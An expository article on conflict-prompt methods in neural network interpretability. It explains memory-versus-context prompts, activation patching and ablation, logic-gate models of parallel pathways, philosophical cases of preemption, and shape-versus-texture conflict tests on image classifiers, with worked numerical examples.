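# Conflict-prompt tests of parallel pathways in neural networks

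## What a conflict prompt is and what it is meant to test

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it, and it can often reach the same answer in more than one way. Asked for a country's capital, it may recall a fact memorized in training or copy a city name from earlier in the text. A conflict prompt is an input in which two such sources support different answers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, use conflict prompts to see which source determines the output and, with further measurements, whether the network has separate internal routes for the two. Most of the evidence comes from language models and from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Older tests gave image classifiers pictures in which an object's shape conflicted with its surface texture.

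In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models the false statement that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. An answer of "London" almost certainly came from the prompt, since nothing a model learns about Poland in training suggests London, while an answer of "Warsaw" came from memory, because the prompt doesn't contain that word.

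If Warsaw replaces London, the prompt becomes an agreement prompt, in which both sources support the same answer. A model that only copies, one that only recalls, and one that does both will all output "Warsaw", so no number of correct answers can distinguish them.

Agreement prompts can also hide the effect of changing a model's internals. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with the Stroop task, in which the model has to name the ink colour of a colour word. Disabling one group of internal features raised the error rate on conflicting items from 2.5% to 20.8% when the previous item was also a conflict, and from 17.5% to 59.2% when it was not. On items where word and ink agreed, the error rate barely changed, so testing only those items would have made the features look irrelevant to the task.

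### The machinery

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers, built as a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) transform the vector at a single position without looking at the others. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$ is

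$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l,$$

where $a_t^l$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads and $m_t^l$ the output of its MLP block. The residual stream is therefore a running sum. After the last layer the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities.

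If one treats the normalization as a fixed scaling, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. That makes it possible to ask how much a given head contributes to "Warsaw" and how much to "London", and the usual summary is the logit difference:

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Warsaw}) - \text{logit}(\text{London}).$$

A positive $D$ favours memory and a negative $D$ favours the prompt. Components that raise the logits of all city names equally don't affect $D$, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over other measures. They also warn that different effects can produce the same change in $D$. For example, a head that lowers London's logit by 2 changes $D$ as much as a head that raises Warsaw's by 2. Indiscriminate damage to the model can also change $D$ by lowering the logit of whichever answer was ahead.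 For conflict prompts, the two logits therefore need to be inspected separately.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zeros, since zero has no special meaning for most components. The choice between these two may matter little in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between the accuracy losses from the two methods.

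Activation patching (also called an interchange intervention) is more selective. It replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from a run on another input. For example, a second prompt might name Rome instead of London. If inserting a head's output from the Rome run into the London run makes the model answer "Rome", then that head carries the copied city, because the memorized fact about Poland is the same in both runs and cannot explain the change. The direction of the swap also matters, because a state can be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Inserting a state from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests sufficiency, and the opposite swap tests whether the original state was necessary.

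With any such intervention there are two quantities to measure. The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher alters a component and lets all later components react. The direct effect is the change when the later components stay at their original values, so that only the component's own addition to the sum counts. For an attention output $A$ that the researcher changes to $\tilde a$ on input $x$, McGrath and colleagues write these as

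$$\text{TE} = \pi(x \mid do(A=\tilde a)) - \pi(x), \qquad \text{DE} = \pi(x \mid do(A=\tilde a,\, M=m(x))) - \pi(x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the logit of interest, $do(\cdot)$ marks a value set by intervention, and $M=m(x)$ means that everything else keeps its original value. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, even though breaking a component should also harm whatever depends on it, because other heads can compensate for an ablated head. As *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) points out, a component with a large direct contribution can therefore have a net effect near zero.

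### Four conditions

A conflict prompt on its own is one cell of a larger design. The full version for the Polish example looks like this:

| Condition | Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | The question, with no statement about Poland's capital | Whether the model has memorized Warsaw |
| Prompt alone | A statement and question about an invented country | Whether the model can copy a city when it has nothing to recall |
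| Agreement | "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", then the question | Whether a second source adds anything to the first |
| Conflict | "The capital of Poland is London", then the question | Which source decides the output |

Without a memory-alone condition, a model that doesn't know a fact can appear to be deferring to the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals test on 31 models and added other kinds of fact, including book authors. Small models almost never gave the correct author when the prompt contradicted it, which looks like strong deference to the prompt. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models (a family of open research models) with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled 0% of the authors even without a conflict, so they had shown no memorized answer for the prompt to override. For world capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters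 recalled 85% or more, so the prompt usually did conflict with an answer they could recall.

The usual remedy is to filter the items. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, kept only statements that the model completed correctly by itself. For vision-language models, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, required the model both to identify the person, building or artwork and to recall the relevant fact about it. Filtering limits the results to facts that the model recalls reliably.

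A prompt that tests memory alone should replace the false statement with a neutral passage of similar length. Deleting the statement also shortens the prompt, and the mere presence of other text affects recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models did not give the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when an irrelevant passage preceded the question. The neutral passage also needs checking, because unrelated text can change how often a model follows the false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model and fell by almost 39 percentage points in a model from the French company Mistral.

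The prompt-alone condition has a different difficulty, because editing the prompt cannot remove a fact from the model's memory. Researchers therefore either use an invented country or ablate the components that carry out recall, and ablation requires that someone has already found those components.

### Controls

A model may answer "London" because the word is common, not because it appears in the prompt. To control for this, each answer should be the copied one in some prompts and the memorized one in others. Yu and colleagues paired every country with the capitals of all the others, for 62,992 prompts in total. London is then the copied answer for Poland and the memorized answer for the United Kingdom, so a general preference for the word favors copying in the first case and memory in the second.

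Some outputs match neither source. In the capitals test the models gave one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of their answers could have been something else. A scoring method that only compares the probabilities of the two candidates cannot detect these other answers. Fouilhé and colleagues scored their models by the generated text and by the two probabilities. The methods agreed closely on how often the answer matched memory (a correlation of about 0.98) and less well on how often it matched the prompt (0.73), mainly because the generated text sometimes contained a third answer. The problem gets worse after an ablation, when a damaged model may produce nonsense. In the Stroop experiment the altered model sometimes wrote "ink" where the second colour belonged, which it had never done before and which should not be counted as a match for either source.

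An answer can also leak from another part of the prompt. If a background passage on Poland mentions Warsaw, the model can copy "Warsaw", which will look like recall. Fouilhé and colleagues blanked out the relevant capital in the encyclopedia passages they used as filler. Their lists of other countries' capitals left out both the country in the question and the country whose real capital served as the false answer.

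The wording of a conflict prompt can also change the result. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the memorized capital in 0% of cases when the prompt ended in a question, and in 95% when it ended in a sentence to complete that began with "Of course". A figure for how much a model relies on its memory therefore means little without the phrasing that produced it, and a careful design uses several phrasings.

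### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that a model has two parallel pathways can mean at least three things, even when the test behind it has all four conditions and passes every control.

*Sufficiency* means that each pathway can produce its answer when the other is absent or silenced. The single-source conditions provide direct evidence about this. *Joint activity* means that both pathways contribute on the same prompt. Single-source conditions cannot show this because each one lacks a source. *Independence* means that each pathway contributes the same amount whether or not the other is active. Testing this requires measuring a pathway's contribution both with the other pathway intact and with it removed.

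*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks an example from the philosophy of causation that shows how the claims differ. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks strike together and either would have broken the bottle alone, philosophers call it overdetermination. If Suzy's rock gets there first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle had she missed, and this is called preemption. Either throw is sufficient in both cases, but both rocks act on the bottle only in the first. Cancelling one throw doesn't distinguish the cases, because the bottle still breaks. Backup heads, which begin to contribute after an ablation, are like Billy's late rock. Mueller noted that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel contributions usually add up, so removing one has a measurable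 effect.

Paraselli and colleagues found a case in which sufficiency holds and independence fails. They put a false statement about a subject, such as a building, before a question and referred to the building either by name or by a picture. They had already filtered for facts the models could recall unaided. Recall depends heavily on MLP blocks at the positions of the building's name, which add memorized facts to the residual stream. When the researchers stopped those positions from attending to the false statement, support for the memorized answer rose a great deal. Most of that gain disappeared when they repeated the intervention while holding the MLP outputs at their earlier values. So the false statement had been suppressing recall through attention, before the MLP blocks could add the memorized fact. This is called gating, in which one signal switches a pathway off instead of outweighing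 it. The same intervention changed little when the building was shown in a picture. The researchers' explanation is that the model takes more layers to recognize what a picture shows, and by then it is too late to suppress recall.

The output alone would not have revealed any of this, because the model answers "London" both when the prompt outscores an active memory pathway and when the memory pathway is off.

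### Two sources need not mean two pathways

A source is a place the answer could come from, such as the prompt, an image or the model's memory. A pathway is a set of internal components that carries information from a source to the output. The writer of a conflict prompt controls the sources, but the number of pathways in the model has to be found by experiment. Early researchers were fairly optimistic about finding two clearly separate pathways. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked attention heads by their importance to the answer from memory and to the answer from context, labelled the top 5% in each ranking "memory heads" and "context heads", and proposed that the two groups play mutually exclusive roles.

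Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether such roles stay the same when the prompt changes. In the small model Gemma-2b, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the conflict consisted of a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the false answer, removing two of those heads reduced that probability instead. For one of the two, the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17. What a head does depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so a role identified with one set of prompts may not hold for another.

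The study by Ortu and colleagues is a sharper warning, I think the sharpest available, against inferring a pathway from the answer it favours.

One test gave GPT-2 small prompts that redefined the iPhone as a Google product, followed by a question about who developed it. Two heads accounted for almost 70% of the attention-head contributions that favoured the memorized answer, "Apple". These heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, a behaviour known as copy suppression, rather than drawing on the word "iPhone", where the model holds the memorized fact. They therefore shifted the logit difference towards the memorized answer by using information from the prompt.

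Two sources of an answer can also share a mechanism that chooses between them. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, divide the task into extracting an answer from memory, extracting one from the context, and choosing between them. They trained models to follow an explicit instruction to use or ignore the context, then found a single direction in the internal state of one layer that controls the choice. The same direction worked in related models without that training. An intervention on the choice will therefore affect both answers even if the two extractions run separately, and a researcher could mistake it for the removal of one pathway.

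A single source can also have several pathways. Pham (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied models that had learned contradictory facts about the same subject, so the conflict was entirely within memory. The results suggest, but do not prove, that distinct circuits (sets of connected components) encode the competing facts. However, different components do not necessarily mean different pathways. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuit-search algorithms can return structurally distinct circuits for different inputs even though the circuits are functionally interchangeable.

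## What each arrangement of pathways predicts

Suppose a model has two separate pathways for naming the capital of Poland, one that recalls Warsaw and one that copies a city from the prompt. The output depends on how the model combines them. The pathways might add their contributions, one might switch the other off, or the answer might need both. These arrangements predict different results when a researcher changes the prompt or removes a pathway, but several of them predict the most noticeable result, a flip from one answer to the other.

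### AND, OR and adding

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use logic gates to describe how several components can feed a single receiving component. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its inputs are active. In an OR gate, any one active input is enough. In what they call an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount, so the receiver's output grows with every active input.

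All three can start from the same sum. Chen and colleagues built a toy network in which two attention heads add to a running total $x$ and one nonlinear step follows. The step uses the function ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$\text{AND: } \text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \text{ReLU}(x).$$

If each head adds 1, then $x=2$ with both heads active, and the AND and OR versions both output 1. With one head removed, $x=1$, so the AND output drops to 0, the OR output stays at 1, and the ADDER output falls by what the missing head contributed.

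So the gates differ in what happens after the addition. In a language model, each logit is a sum, but the printed answer is the one with the highest logit. Two pathways that add in the logits can therefore look like an OR gate to someone who reads only the answers.

The gates a researcher finds also depend on the direction of the intervention. *Denoising* tests sufficiency by copying a state from a clean run, which shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, where an altered prompt removes it. *Noising* tests necessity by copying a state from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda use gates to show why the two can disagree. In an OR with two inputs, denoising either input restores the behaviour, but noising either one alone does nothing because the other is still clean, so noising misses both. In an AND, noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising one does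 nothing while the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both.

Their example of an AND is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron works because its saved value already reflects both words. Denoising can therefore show that a component is sufficient without showing what it depends on.

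### Automated searches and the OR gate

Most automated searches for circuits use noising, so they should have trouble with OR gates. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for their own algorithm, ACDC, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its corrupted value. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently deletes that connection.

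The test case was a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, $x$ and $y$, that each output 1, followed by an MLP block that computes $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$. ACDC recovered only one head. It deleted the first head it tried, because the second kept the output at 1, and then had to keep the second. A method that learns a mask over components also found one head, plus several unnecessary nodes. A method that ranks heads by gradients found neither. With both heads active, the input to the ReLU is −1, where the slope is zero, so a small change in either head doesn't affect the output. Conmy and colleagues thought easy fixes existed and that explaining real language models should come first.

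Chen and colleagues proposed a fix two years later. They run the same search with noising and with denoising, and label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tried this on GPT-2 small with the indirect object identification task, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how far the output probabilities moved. Removing two AND connections moved them about as far as removing one. Removing a single OR connection moved them very little, and removing two ADDER connections moved them much further than removing one.

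The labels passed that check, but the check wasn't fully independent, because Chen and colleagues used the same kind of single and double removals to decide that both searches should keep equal numbers of connections. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising set and are mislabeled AND.

Their OR connections also came almost entirely from components with the same function, such as several induction heads (heads that continue a repeated pattern) feeding one later head. This is evidence of spare copies of one function, but it provides little evidence about recall and copying, which are different functions. The ADDER gates contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds, which fits Mueller's remark that parallel contributions in language models usually add.

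The right label can depend on the researcher's goal. *CLUE* (2025), a method for making a model forget chosen information, treats ADDER connections as OR in the circuit for the material to forget and as AND in the circuit for the material to keep. Both choices are cautious, because they mean removing every contributor to the unwanted knowledge and preserving every contributor to the rest.

### A worked example

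Let route 1 be recall, which adds 3 logits to its answer, and let route 2 be copying, which adds 2 to its own. Ignore every token except Warsaw and London, and let both start at zero. The probability of Warsaw is then

$$P(\text{Warsaw}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}},$$

where $D$ is again Warsaw's logit minus London's.

On an agreement prompt, both routes support Warsaw. If their contributions add, $D=5$ and Warsaw has a probability of 0.99. Removing route 1 lowers $D$ to 2 and the probability to 0.88. The model answers "Warsaw" both times, so a researcher who records only the answers will miss the 3-logit drop and may conclude that route 1 does nothing.

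On a conflict prompt, route 2 supports London. If the routes add, $D=3-2=1$ and the probability of Warsaw is 0.73. If route 1 instead gates route 2 off, copying contributes nothing, so $D=3$ and the probability of Warsaw is 0.95.

Removing route 1 eliminates recall, and copying contributes its 2 logits, either because nothing was blocking it or because the block is gone too. In both cases $D=-2$, and London has a probability of 0.88. The change in answer shows that copying can produce London when recall is absent, but not whether copying was active before the removal.

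The intact probabilities differ, but 0.95 is evidence of a gate only if one knows how strong each route is, because two adding routes with strengths of 5 and 2 would also produce 0.95. One can measure these strengths in the single-source conditions. If memory alone gives its answer a lead of 3 and the prompt alone gives its answer a lead of 2, memory should lead by 1 on the conflict prompt if the routes add. This assumes that copying is as strong for an invented country as for Poland, which may not be true.

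A more direct test removes route 1 while holding route 2 at the value it had in the intact run. If the routes were adding, that value is 2, and London still has a probability of 0.88. If route 1 was gating route 2 off, that value is 0, so $D=0$ and the two cities tie at 0.50. The cities also tie if route 2 is a backup that becomes active only when route 1 is removed, because it was also inactive in the intact run. The test distinguishes routes that were already active from routes that became active after the removal, but it doesn't distinguish gating from backup.

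The size of $D$ matters as well as its sign. Suppose copying contributed 1 logit in the intact run and 2 after the removal. Holding it at 1 gives $D=-1$, which makes London the more likely answer, with a probability of 0.73. The sign alone would suggest plain addition, even though half of copying's final strength appeared only after the removal.

### One removal is not enough

Another test of independence is to compare how much $D$ falls when route 1 is removed with route 2 in place and with route 2 already gone. On the conflict prompt, if the routes add, $D$ falls by 3 in both cases. With a gate, it falls by 3 when route 2 is gone but by 5 when route 2 is in place, because removing route 1 deletes recall and also releases copying. On the agreement prompt with the same gate and route 2 in place, $D$ falls by only 1, from 3 to 2, because the released copying route supports the same answer.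 Under a gate, removing only route 1 can therefore give an estimate of 5 or 1 for a route whose own contribution is 3.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that activation patching has this problem in general. The effect that patching measures for one component includes an interaction term that reflects how much that component's effect depends on the states of the others. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, components whose importance depended on other components either went undetected or looked more important than they were.

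The exhaustive solution is to remove every possible subset. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for groups of neurons. The number of runs doubles with every neuron added, so ten neurons need 1,024. Even then, the answer depends on what replaces the removed activity, because setting the neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

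Removal and patching can also disagree when the routes simply add. In the agreement prompt, $D=5$. Removing recall leaves $D=2$, so the answer is still Warsaw. Patching in the recall route's output from a run about the United Kingdom makes recall add 3 to London instead, so $D$ becomes $-3+2=-1$ and the answer flips. Removal lowers $D$ by 3, but patching lowers it by 6 because it also adds support for London. In effect, patching creates a conflict inside the model that the prompt did not contain.

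Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves the general version for an idealized additive network. Removing a component changes the score by that component's own contribution, while patching changes it by the difference between its contributions in two runs. Neither quantity limits the other. In the simplest construction, two components each contribute −0.5 on an input that should score below zero and +1 on a matching input that should score above zero. The first input scores −1. Removing either component raises the score to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged, but patching either one raises it to +0.5 and reverses the decision. Neither component compensates for the other's removal, although the network looks as if it has backups because its decision stays the same under every single removal and reverses under every single patch.

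In real transformers, the pathways' contributions don't add exactly, even without a gate. Removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, and so changes the MLP's output too. In small transformers that Khemais trained on a synthetic task, the additive model made worse predictions as this interaction grew (a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations). A small departure from addition is therefore weak evidence for a gate.

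### A component that only suppresses

The removed component may only suppress an answer, without carrying one of its own. Suppose it only lowers London's logit by 3 whenever London appears in the prompt. Copying adds 2, so London ends up at −1 and Warsaw at 0, which gives $D=1$ and a probability of 0.73 for Warsaw. Removing the component raises London's logit to 2 and its probability to 0.88. Holding copying at its intact value doesn't change this result, because copying adds 2 with or without the component.

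These probabilities match those of two adding routes, although the component recalls nothing. If the model also recalls Warsaw elsewhere, that recall adds the same amount to $D$ before and after the removal, so $D$ still changes by the same amount. The two heads that Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small have this kind of effect.

Measuring the Warsaw and London logits separately distinguishes a suppressor from a recall route. Removing a recall route lowers the Warsaw logit by 3 and doesn't change the London logit, while removing a suppressor raises the London logit by 3 and doesn't change the Warsaw logit. A memory-alone prompt also distinguishes them. Without London in the prompt, the suppressor has nothing to act on, so removing it has no effect, but removing a recall route still lowers the Warsaw logit by 3.

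Patching can show what information the component carries. If a second prompt states that the capital of Italy is London, patching in a recall route's state from that run would add support for Rome. Patching in a pure suppressor's state would change nothing, because both prompts contain the same false city.

Suppressors also make it harder to evaluate a whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a proposed circuit can appear to recover the model's full performance with only half of the helpful components if it also leaves out the ones that suppress the correct answer.

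### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers had the same difficulty defining causation. On the simplest counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains how this test fails when causes are redundant. In the preemption case, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. The simple view wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it.

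One remedy describes the case with equations. Let $ST$ and $BT$ stand for the two throws, $SH$ and $BH$ for the two hits, and $BS$ for the bottle shattering, each equal to 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH.$$

Setting $ST$ to 0 leaves $BS$ at 1, because Billy's rock now hits. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so the actual value of $BH$ is 0. If $BH$ is held at that value and $ST$ is set to 0, the bottle does not break. If $SH$ is held at its actual value of 1, the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws. So Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to break. Holding route 2 at its intact value while removing route 1 is the same test. Formal definitions of causation, such as the one in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015), build on this idea.

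Freezing one cause at its actual value does not reveal the other's contribution under overdetermination, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same time. Billy's rock actually hits, so holding that fixed keeps the bottle broken whatever Suzy does. Revealing her contribution requires giving Billy's throw a value it did not have. For a neural network, that means removing both routes together as well as each one alone.

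One cause can also preempt another in different ways. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other pull her trigger. This resembles a gate that stops copying before it has produced anything. In another example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" The soldiers hear both orders, but only the major's influences them because he has the higher rank. A neural network could work like this if both routes produced an answer and a later mechanism chose between them, much as the direction that Minder and colleagues found controls a choice.

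In that case, the result of the holding test depends on where the researcher applies it. The copying heads are active in the intact run, even though the later mechanism discards their answer. If the researcher holds their outputs fixed and removes recall, London wins, as it would if the routes had been adding. The tie appears only if the researcher instead holds what copying contributes to the final logits, after the choice. The philosopher David Lewis's treatment of the soldiers is closer to a conflict prompt. The soldiers act differently if only the major's order changes, but not if only the sergeant's does.

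Mueller argues that standard interpretability methods have these blind spots because they mostly change one component at a time. In a case of overdetermination, two neurons might each be able to push a later component close to its maximum. Removing either neuron alone barely lowers that component's output, so the search discards both, although removing the pair would destroy the behaviour. This leaves the researcher with no obvious component to start from. Preemption is easier to deal with because backups usually compensate only in part. The search can therefore find the main component, and a second search with that component removed can find its backup.

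Mueller argues that even if neural networks work in degrees and every contributor leaves some measurable trace, the all-or-nothing problem returns because researchers usually set a threshold and discard whatever falls below it. Mueller also considers missing a few components a problem, because networks may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, and the search would then miss those kinds more often.

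Mueller's remedy is to inject activity into inactive components as well as remove it from active ones, and to use more varied data. The first part generalizes the combination of noising and denoising. The second helps distinguish components that look redundant on a narrow set of prompts, such as a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms, which may both raise the logits of country names.

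On an agreement prompt, recall and copying both raise Warsaw's logit, so an upper limit on that logit could hide either one. On a conflict prompt they raise different logits, so such a limit can't hide one behind the other. But a conflict prompt doesn't reveal how the routes combine when they agree. Suppose that only the larger of two contributions to the same answer counts, which is the numerical version of an OR. This rule gives the same figures as adding on the conflict prompt, but on the agreement prompt $D$ is 3 instead of 5.

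### Predictions compared

Every row of the table uses a strength of 3 for recall and 2 for copying. The gate is active on both kinds of prompt. In the AND row, the two routes together add 5 logits to an answer they both support, and neither adds anything alone. In the last row, the researcher removes the suppressor, and route 2 is still copying.

| Arrangement | Agreement: P(Warsaw) before → after removing route 1 | Conflict: P(Warsaw), intact | Conflict: P(London), route 1 removed | Conflict: P(London), route 1 removed and route 2 held | Conflict: change in logits after removing route 1 |
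|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes add | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Warsaw −3 |
| OR (only the larger contribution counts) | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Warsaw −3 |
| Route 1 gates route 2 off, or route 2 is a backup | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Warsaw −3, London +2 |
| AND (the answer needs both routes) | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Removed component only suppresses London | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | London +3 |

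## Conflict tests that look only at the answer

The simplest conflict test counts how often each answer wins and treats the source of the winning answer as the one the model relies on. It needs no access to a model's internals, so anyone who can query a model can run it. Researchers have used such a test on image classifiers since 2018, and their dispute over what it measures also applies to language models.

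### A cat with an elephant's skin

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify an image by sliding small filters over it, layer after layer. According to one account, they recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. According to another, they mostly detect surface patterns such as fur. Tests on ordinary photographs can't distinguish between the two accounts, because a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat.

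In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) produced 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. The shapes and textures came from 16 categories. Four CNNs and a group of volunteers classified the same images. The volunteers saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

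Among the answers that matched either cue, the volunteers chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The CNNs mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. But architecture alone does not determine which cue a network follows. The figure for ResNet-50 rose to 81% when the researchers trained it on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, in which texture no longer predicts the category.

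The study had single-source baselines, but the one for shape was weak. Geirhos and colleagues built the conflict images only from textures and objects that all four CNNs classified correctly. The objects were ordinary photographs on a white background, which contain both cues, so classifying them correctly did not show that shape alone was enough. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which come closer to isolating shape. The CNNs may need texture, or these images may just look unlike anything in their training data. The researchers used conflict images because they look more like natural photographs than silhouettes and edge drawings do.

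### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The usual summary of such a test is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. Some invented counts for 1,000 images show the consequences:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
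|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 200 | 200 | 75% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 920 | 75% |
| C, before retraining | 200 | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| C, after retraining | 150 | 50 | 800 | 75% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although A names one of the two cues in 80% of the images and B in 8%. After retraining, C gives fewer shape answers than before, but its shape bias triples because its texture answers fall by a larger proportion. The higher score could be mistaken for an improvement in recognizing shapes.

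Something like this happens in real networks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduced the numerical precision of ResNets from 32 bits to as few as 2. As precision fell, shape bias on the conflict images rose, while accuracy on ordinary photographs got worse. When they measured shape and texture recognition separately, both declined.

The share of answers that match neither cue can also be large. CNNs trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, choose among 1,000 classes. When Kim and colleagues counted every class as a possible answer, the CNNs named the shape in 4% of the conflict images on average and the texture in 21%, so about 75% of answers matched neither. Restricting the answers to the benchmark's preselected classes raised the figures to 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with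 all the classes and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and images.

### Problems with the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer carries over colour and local shapes as well as texture. In one image, a boat given the "texture" of chairs contains pieces of chair outlines. The transferred pattern covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a CNN because CNNs pool evidence from the whole image. The volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged unsure people towards shape. All of this would exaggerate the contrast between people and machines.

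Kim and colleagues tested for the leak by comparing how well networks recognized each category in the conflict images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. Recognition of the supposed shape cue correlated with recognition of the edge drawings but not of the silhouettes, so the networks were responding to local contours more than whole outlines. Recognition of the texture cue also correlated with performance on the shape images, which should not happen if the cue contained only texture.

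They also asked 22 people to name both cues in the conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. If a person can't identify the texture, choosing the shape isn't evidence that they prefer shapes. Some of the shape choices behind the volunteers' 95.9% may have come from images like that.

### Winning a conflict and being needed

Another problem, which better images would not solve, is that a source's *dominance* can differ from the network's *reliance* on it. Dominance means that the source decides the output when sources disagree, while reliance is how much ordinary performance depends on that source.

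Suppose texture adds 3 to the score of its category, shape adds 2, and no other category scores above 1. The network then picks the texture's category in every conflict. But removing the texture from an ordinary photograph leaves the correct category ahead by at least 1, so accuracy doesn't fall. Conversely, if other objects hide the outline in most ordinary photographs, a network may depend heavily on texture even though it picks the shape's category whenever the outline is clear.

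Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance directly, by weakening one cue at a time without adding a competing one. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid breaks up the outline of the whole object (global shape), and a 6×6 grid also breaks up its parts (local shape). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept, with figures for 20 human participants. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

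| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
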